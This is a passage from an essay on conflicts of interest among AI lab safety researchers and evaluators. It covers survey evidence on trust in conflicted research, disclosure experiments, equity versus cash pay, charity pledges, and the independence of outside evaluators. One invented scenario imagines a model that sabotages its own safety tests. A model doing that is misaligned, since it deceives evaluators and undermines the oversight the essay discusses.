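Trust fell by 28 percent on average. For the economics findings alone, it fell by 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among ordinary economists and 25 percent among the elite group. These percentages depend on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20 percent fall and "seriously undermines" as 50 percent. When they used the language model GPT-4 Omni to convert the phrases, the figures were 50 and 75 percent. The comparisons between kinds of conflict are therefore more reliable than the overall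 level.

The researchers also estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39 percent less than an otherwise identical one without a conflict. This is more than 28 percent because readers suspect some papers before they see any disclosure. Suppose that they would give a clean paper 100 points of trust and a conflicted one 61, and expect 39 percent of papers to be conflicted. Before the disclosure they give

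0.39 × 61 + 0.61 × 100 ≈ 85 points.

The disclosure lowers this to 61, a fall of 28 percent, but a conflicted paper is still 39 percent below a clean one. In general,

discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r)),

where r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted.

Barrios and colleagues took λ from 551 articles in the *American Economic Review*, of which 39 percent had a potential conflict (the discount is also 39 percent, by coincidence). With a broader definition of conflict, they put the share at 65 percent, according to the magazine Chicago Booth Review. That would raise the discount to about 53 percent.

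The difference between the two measures matters for lab staff because most readers already know who employs them. A reader who has always assumed that Ruth owns shares won't trust her less when she says so, but he may still be giving her views too much weight. Someone who already distrusts everyone in AI should not apply the full discount again when a researcher discloses a shareholding.

The results varied a lot by type of conflict:

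| What readers learned about the author or data | Fall in trust | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the results | 52% | 58% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| An interested company paid the author a consulting fee | 40% | 41% |
| The author earned $400,000 testifying for a private company | 36% | 37% |
| An interested company gave the author a research grant | 34% | 35% |
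| The author earned $400,000 testifying for the government | 21% | 22% |
| The data belonged to an interested company | 20% | 24% |
| The author had written a book with the same conclusion | 12% | 13% |

Trust fell by 37 percent when the consulting fee was $10,000 and by 44 percent when it was $1 million, so a fee a hundred times as large lowered trust by only seven more percentage points. If readers are right about this, whether a safety researcher owns shares matters much more than whether the shares are worth $1 million or $10 million. But nobody in the survey considered an author whose entire fortune depended on the result.

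A sponsor's right to review the paper reduced readers' trust the most. When readers learned that the company had given up this right, their trust rose by 12 percent, with almost all of the increase coming from economists. This is consistent with the medical trials described earlier, where a funder's influence over a trial mattered more than the funding itself.

Readers in the survey lowered their trust only mildly when an author had a reputation to protect, although such authors may find it very hard to change their minds. Luigi Zingales, one of the survey's researchers, published a criticism of economists' ties to business in 2013, so he has such a reputation himself. By his team's figures, readers should trust the survey about 13 percent less for that reason.

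Readers partly discounted even findings that went against a company's interest. In a study of ride-sharing that used a company's private data, trust fell by 27 percent when the result favoured the industry and by 13 percent when it did not. In the invented example, a statement against interest was not discounted at all. The readers may have been unfair, or they may have suspected that a company would release mildly unfavourable results and hold back worse ones. The same suspicion is reasonable when a lab approves an employee's criticism.

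Economists were also more lenient towards their own field. When a finding was about a financial trading strategy and its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, finance economists lowered their trust by 15 percent, and economists who study competition between companies lowered theirs by 36 percent. When the author was a paid witness in a supermarket merger, competition economists lowered their trust by 23 percent and finance economists by 39 percent.

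Specialists did not trust their own field's findings less at the start, which suggests they had not already allowed for conflicts of interest there. Barrios and colleagues conclude that economists underestimate the bias of their closest colleagues. The sample included only about 70 competition economists, and the trading question came in six versions, so roughly a dozen of them would have seen the $1 million fee. The exact gaps are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is still a reason for caution when lab researchers vouch for each other, or when campaigners do.

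### Whether the distrust is deserved

Barrios and colleagues also compared readers' distrust with evidence of actual bias. They combined 53 medical articles and found that the odds of a favourable result were 1.39 times as high in studies with industry ties. If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 58 percent of those with industry ties would.

They calculated from the central bank study described earlier that a rational reader of economics research who learned of the authors' employer should lower her trust by 16 percent. They considered this close to the 14.5 percent fall in trust for an expert witness who had worked for the government. But elsewhere they report a fall of only 8 percent for that witness when the disclosure didn't mention his pay, so the two results are less similar than they appear.

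They also asked GPT-4 Omni the survey questions, and its answers were broadly similar to people's. This is a weak check, because the model learned from text written by people with the same suspicions. The survey may exaggerate how harshly experts act in practice. A service that recommends research to family doctors was 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to choose papers whose authors disclosed industry ties. Barrios and colleagues think this gap understates the experts' doubt, since the people choosing may not want to offend powerful authors.

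In their model, as in the invented example, a conflict makes an author report a result in some share of cases whether or not the evidence supports it. We can therefore roughly convert their findings into that share and apply the share to the expert who is right 80 percent of the time. In the row for readers, we assume the same prior and statistical power that the researchers used for central banks.

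| Source of the estimate | How often the conflict decides the answer | Belief after "a pause would do harm" |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 0% | 80% |
| Medical studies of all kinds | 16% | 72% |
| Central bank studies | 50% | 60% |
| Readers' average discount | 68% | 56% |
| Observational medical studies | 91% | 51% |

Simply taking 39 percent off the 80 would give 49 percent, which would treat the expert's word as evidence against her own claim. The estimates based on studies may be too high, because selection effects could explain some of the gap. The observational row is especially extreme because its largest differences come from research on passive smoking and indoor tanning.

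These figures describe published findings, while an opinion about a pause is a strategic judgement about governments, rival companies and AI systems that nobody has built yet. Readers in the survey were told that the papers had passed peer review at a good journal. Nobody peer-reviews a researcher's post about a pause, which is a reason to discount it more. But the survey compared authors who had conflicts with authors who had none, and in the pause dispute the rival expert often has a conflict too. If Ruth and Naomi deserve the same discount, applying it to both makes a listener less certain but doesn't help him decide which of them to believe.

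Zingales examined how a panel of economists responded to the claim that typical chief executives are paid more than they contribute to their companies. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely to disagree. Boards may prefer economists who already think executives deserve their pay, so the comparison doesn't show how many changed their minds. But it suggests that conflicted and independent experts can differ at least as much in their opinions as in their research findings.

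For an opinion about a pause, the middle of the table seems the most reasonable place to start. Such an opinion leaves far more room for judgement than a randomised drug trial, but few safety researchers resemble tobacco industry consultants. A listener who thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true might raise that to between 60 and 70 percent on a conflicted expert's word alone, then adjust for what he knows about her.

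### An expert who anticipates the discount

These calculations treat bias as a fixed habit, but a speaker may choose her words with the listener's reaction in mind. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and her advice is more informative when their interests are closer.

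Suppose an official must choose the length of a pause, and the best length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. An expert knows the best length but would prefer a pause one month shorter. If the official believed her exact figures, she would name a figure one month too low. He would expect this and add a month, so she would subtract two, and soon he could learn nothing from her exact figures.

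She can still credibly say "short" or "long". The official takes "short" to mean 0 to 8 months and chooses 4, and takes "long" to mean 8 to 12 months and chooses 10. If the best length is exactly 8 months, she wants 7, which is equally far from 4 and 10. Below 8 she prefers that he choose 4, and above 8 she prefers 10, so she has no reason to lie. "Long", the answer that goes against her bias, is also more precise, because it narrows the range to four months instead of eight. If she wanted the pause to be at least three months shorter than the best length, nothing she said would help him. If she wanted it only a week shorter, she could credibly distinguish five ranges.

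This model fits a chief executive negotiating with a government better than it fits Ruth, who sincerely believes what she says. It also shows a danger in applying a predictable standard discount. In an online discussion of high estimates of AI risk, one participant said they found the specialists' arguments persuasive but lowered the resulting estimate to about 5 percent because they worried about bias. The participant suspected that this habit rewards specialists for naming more extreme figures. Another thought the incentive could exist but had not seen anyone respond to it.

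The expert in this model can't prove anything she says. Economists have also studied experts who can prove their claims. Under some assumptions, such an expert reveals everything, because listeners assume that whatever she leaves out would hurt her case. Outsiders can draw the same inference about a lab that says its unreleased models are safe enough to continue training but won't let them see the test results. The inference is weaker if publishing the results would help attackers, and it should count against the company more than against Ruth, who may not be allowed to publish them.

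## Do disclosure, refusing equity and donation pledges remove the problem?

Listeners who discount a researcher's views try to correct for a conflict of interest but leave it in place. Researchers and their employers can also address the conflict itself by disclosing it, refusing equity or pledging it to charity, making it easier for staff to quit, or letting outsiders check a lab's work. None of these measures deals with all four problems of lying, motivated reasoning, selection and silence.

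### Advice about jars of coins

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it made matters worse in a well-known experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) and detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same title. The researchers asked some of 147 students to estimate the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The other students acted as advisers. They examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

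Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. With half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in bold type under each suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money.

| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's pay per round |
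|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure departed further from the advice, but only by about $2.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their errors were significantly larger, and they earned less, though the drop in pay narrowly missed significance. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue the coins, and individual guesses were less accurate.

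Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned, which they call moral licensing. She may also exaggerate to compensate, because she expects the listener to discount her advice.

The advisers also earned money for accurate private estimates. Those who disclosed their conflict suggested values $7.10 above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 for those who did not. The experiment therefore mostly shows how disclosure affects deliberate exaggeration. If Ruth, the invented model tester, sincerely believes that a pause would do harm, her public position matches her private view. Disclosing her shares might still make her less careful about checking her reasons, but the coin-jar experiment didn't test that.

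### Later experiments

In a second experiment that Cain describes, 261 people either gave advice on or estimated the prices of four houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and her advisers also gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflicts. Both studies found that disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates people made after receiving the advice, but the combined results showed that those people earned less with disclosure.

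Other experiments found no such harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not think deception was more acceptable once they had disclosed. In another experiment, on financial advice, disclosure hurt the advisers but not their clients.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that several studies in which disclosure helped had made it unrealistically easy to catch a liar. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback exposed anyone whose advice fell outside it. In another, a listener could choose to impose sanctions, which automatically punished any adviser who had given bad advice. By contrast, a doctor who prescribed too many opioids may have believed they were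 right for her patients, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

This argument applies well to the pause dispute, since nobody can check Ruth's opinion against the true effect of a pause. But Cain is defending his own result. The article declares no conflicts of interest, which may be right about money, but his reputation is also at stake.

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help someone estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When the advisers could not avoid a conflict, those who disclosed it overstated the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. When advisers could turn the conflict down, 63 percent accepted it if it would stay secret and 33 percent if they had to disclose it. A version with 248 university alumni produced a similar drop, from 39 to 16 percent.

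If labs had to publish which safety researchers owned shares, some researchers might decline the shares. But the advisers who turned down the conflict of interest earned only about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it, whereas a safety researcher who declined shares could be giving up millions of dollars.

Even a clear warning may not protect the listener. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions after seeing a suggested figure, such as 141 million or 422 million for the American population, which was 281 million. Their answers shifted towards the suggested figure even when a note said that its source wanted the answer to be too high or too low. An estimate that AI carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe could similarly influence a reader who knows that its source owns shares. Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that people corrected for bias better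 when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side, but unbiased advice about a pause is hard to find.

### What AI papers disclose

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to protect AI systems from theft and attack. It follows the disclosure rules of RAND, a policy research organisation, and its disclosure statement covers four of the twelve authors. Three work for Irregular, which tests AI models for frontier labs and governments, and two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. The fourth co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

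The statement also lists the recommendations that could bring each company business, so sceptical readers know which passages to check. One calls for standards for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), a service Irregular sells. That recommendation ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and the authors acknowledge that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. RAND gave peer reviewers the full statement before they began and asked them whether the methods could have favoured the authors' companies. The statement does not cover the author from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, although the title page names her employer.

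*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, for disclosing too little. The 2024 article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. A pause would be such a policy. The article left out the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were giving personal views, but didn't name the companies.

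Casper and colleagues call these ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests intent, but they don't show that there was any. The article's authors may have been following the academic habit of listing a university. Still, a legislator's assistant who read only the article would not have known that some of its authors had companies that regulation might affect.

Disclosure could discourage some lies and help readers decide how much to trust an author. But the RAND paper's authors still had the same shares and customers after disclosing them, so any motivated reasoning would have continued. Disclosure also doesn't reveal what a researcher decided not to write.

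### Joe Carlsmith's equity

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He supports the right kind of global ban on building it until researchers understand much better how to make it safe. He also thought Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the AI race, even if its rivals carried on.

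Carlsmith nevertheless planned to accept equity. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares fall, but acknowledged that the equity might still distort his incentives.

Adam Scholl asked why he felt comfortable with this. Scholl considered it a basic precaution that people who evaluate an AI model should not stand to lose a huge sum if they find that further training is unsafe. He thought people with influence over risk assessment would ideally also sell their shares in other AI companies, though he accepted that this is difficult when those companies are so closely tied to the whole stock market. Anthropic's listing has made this harder, since anyone who saves through an index fund may now own some of it.

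Another participant wondered whether a person whom equity could sway was right for the job. Someone replied that human survival will rarely be obviously at stake in a particular case, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. The risk of such rationalising is a better reason to refuse equity than the fear that safety staff would knowingly choose money over survival.

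The Anthropic employee who thinks his social circle biases him more than his shares do gave further reasons for keeping them. He said he had perhaps never thought about his equity while arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. He also said that if the equity's value influenced his actions much, he would work harder to reduce his taxes. When someone objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, he agreed that outsiders need not believe him. His point about taxes is stronger because it concerns his behavior rather than his awareness, but someone who enjoys being rich may still neglect their taxes because they find the forms boring.

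Carlsmith conceded more, accepting that equity could bias his judgement and that, even without bias, the best decision for a shareholder might not be the best one for the world. He weighed this against how much he could donate, but also against his own security, his freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, and his ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the equity for now and give it up later if his role or the situation changed enough. The difficulty with this plan is that he would still own the shares when deciding whether they had become a problem.

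Participants also discussed how equity affects the way others respond to a warning. One cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about the employee doing so, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a role where people needed to see that he had no conflict of interest. Another thought a shareholder who asks for caution might be more persuasive to colleagues, because they can see that she would lose money too, but expected outsiders to have more trust in someone without shares. Outsiders struggle to tell what benefits a company, and many already believe AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

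### Cash for safety staff

Carlsmith described several possible pay policies without endorsing any. Frontier labs could pay everyone in cash instead of shares, or do this only for safety staff while keeping their total pay comparable to other employees'. If labs did neither, they could pay safety staff less, or critics could press them to accept large voluntary pay cuts. He pointed out that lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive to researchers who care about both safety and money and could earn more by making models more capable.

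Comparable pay in cash avoids that problem, and companies could easily afford it. Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 safety staff at four labs. Paying each of them $500,000 a year in cash instead of shares would cost about $187 million a year, which is close to what Anthropic alone took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would also keep the shares they would otherwise have given to those staff.

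The employees would give up more, because cash pay offers no chance of the gains in share price that made early Anthropic staff rich. A company could pay cash equal to the shares' value on the grant date, but adding a bonus that grew with the share price would recreate the conflict.

Cash would probably make Ruth freer to speak. With half her equity unvested, a 1 percent chance of losing her job cost her $20,000 in expectation. Suppose instead that the lab paid her $550,000 a year in cash as she earned it, and that she needed four months to find another job. Her expected loss would be

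0.01 × $550,000 × 4/12 ≈ $1,800.

A cash bonus that she received only after four years would restore much of the old pressure.

The effect on her opinions might be smaller. Suppose that equity accounted for a third of the invented expert's 30 percent bias, and that cash removed it. The conflict would then decide her answer 20 percent of the time, and hearing her say that a pause would do harm would raise a listener's belief from 50 percent to

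0.84 / (0.84 + 0.36) = 70%,

instead of 66 percent. If the Anthropic employee is right that equity contributes only a tiny fraction of his bias, switching to cash would hardly change how far people should trust his opinion.

### Money promised to charity

A researcher who has pledged shares to charity won't get rich from those shares, but she still has a reason to want their price to rise. The charitable motive may even be stronger than the selfish one. Someone who lost half of $44 million in equity could live much as before. But if she had planned to give that $22 million to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 (an illustrative figure), 4,400 fewer lives would be saved. She may also feel less ashamed of wanting to protect the share price, because she wouldn't benefit personally.

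A careful altruist would not oppose a pause for that reason alone. A pause that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. But she has to estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk, if at all, and her hopes for the charity give her a reason to prefer a low estimate. A pledge therefore still leaves room for motivated reasoning.

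The employee who defended his equity recognised that his pledge was still a source of bias. But he thought his own shares added very little to that bias, because his colleagues together hold far more equity and want to support similar causes. He estimated that without any shares he would still have 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. This is a good argument that one person's refusal of equity does little to reduce bias. It also implies that employees' pledges could bias a colleague who has given up all her own equity, or a researcher at a nonprofit that hopes for a donation.

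Some donors seem to have become more dependent on the share price. An employee who has helped colleagues plan their donations believes that many used money from earlier share sales to exercise more options. For tax reasons, this could greatly increase what they can give if the shares rise, but it also gives them more to lose from a pause. Another participant replied that there is no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before the money is used.

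A donor could stop a gift's value from depending on the share price by giving shares to a charity that sold them immediately. Many of Anthropic's staff cannot do this until spring 2027. A pledge can also restrict how the money is used. The employee who pledged half of his equity to charities now thinks this may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good, even without the tax savings and the company's match. Advocates of a pause need political support, so money restricted to charities may be less useful to them.

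### Savings, friends and conditions for quitting

After Elmore told lab staff to quit, the commenter Jason asked how people who took these jobs anyway could protect their judgement. He suggested that they live well below their salary and save most of the rest, keep enough friends outside the lab, and publicly state the conditions under which they would leave. He also wanted them to have a plan for checking as objectively as possible whether the job was changing them, but asked what it would look like.

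Saving reduces the fear of losing a salary. If Ruth takes home $330,000 a year and spends $110,000, each year at the lab pays for two years without work. She could then speak out or leave more easily, and would have less need to persuade herself that the job is harmless. Savings would help a colleague on an H-1B visa much less, because they would not extend the 60-day limit on staying in the US after the job ends.

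Friends outside the lab could ease a pressure on Ruth that savings and cash pay don't remove, because she could voice doubts to them and would still have them if she resigned. They would be less useful for correcting her opinions if they all worked at another lab or all campaigned for a pause. The Anthropic employee thinks that the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's views of these questions at least ten times as much as equity does. If he is right, Ruth might learn more from friends in other cities or professions. Another participant thought that anyone surrounded by people with the same beliefs, including pessimists about AI, should have an explicit plan for dealing with that bias, so Naomi, the invented pause campaigner, would need one too.

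Jason distinguished yellow lines, where a person would seriously consider changing course, from red lines, where she has already promised to do so. Ruth's red line might be that she will resign within a month if the lab releases a model that her team has reported for sabotaging its own safety tests. If she published this before taking the job, she would set the standard before she had a lab salary to protect, and she would be embarrassed to abandon it later. If the lab's communications rules prevented her from publishing it, she could give a copy to friends outside the lab.

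Such a promise is most useful against gradual change, because Ruth could compare the company's behaviour with what she once considered unacceptable. It protects her less against events she didn't foresee, and she could always persuade herself that a particular case falls just short of the line. She could carry out Jason's fourth suggestion by writing down her opinion of a pause before her first day and asking a friend to question her about it every year. Jason thought it possible that no safeguard works well enough to matter.

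### Evaluators who depend on the labs

Outside evaluators could make the public less reliant on what lab employees say, but they have conflicts too. Irregular sells evaluations to the labs whose models it tests, so it could lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report. A rule against taking payment from labs would remove this reason to be lenient, but evaluators would still need the labs' permission to examine unreleased models, and they could lose that access after a harsh report.

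Legal research on conflicted advice recommends keeping experts from knowing whose interests they are serving, and requiring or subsidising second opinions. The first would be difficult inside Anthropic, where an evaluator can hardly avoid knowing whose model she is testing. But labs could all pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators and send a second group to repeat some of the tests. No evaluator would then need to please a lab to get more work. A law or contract would also have to guarantee access, or a lab could still shut out an evaluator it disliked.

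METR's work inside Anthropic is some evidence that the company is keeping its September promise to admit outside evaluators, though the work began before Amodei announced that promise. It is less clear that Anthropic kept his other promise, to remove only sensitive information, because it reportedly redacted so much of METR's evidence.

The redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its word, because informative evidence can also be dangerous to publish. But outsiders cannot tell whether it removed those passages because they were dangerous or embarrassing. This matters at least as much as who pays the evaluators, since the readers surveyed by Barrios and colleagues distrusted a company's right to review results even more than a consulting fee. Anthropic could ease the doubt by letting a second outsider, whom it did not choose, read the removed passages and say publicly whether each cut was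 justified. OpenAI's promise should be judged the same way, since giving evaluators access does little for the public if the company controls what they can report.

Evaluators who work inside a lab for months may also become more like its staff. They make friends there, learn its secrets and may start to hope for a job. Labs could limit their stays to fixed periods, and evaluators could agree to own no shares in frontier labs and to wait a year or two before joining one they had examined. But short stays give evaluators less time to learn how a company works, and a stay long enough for that may also be long enough for the staff to change the evaluators' minds.
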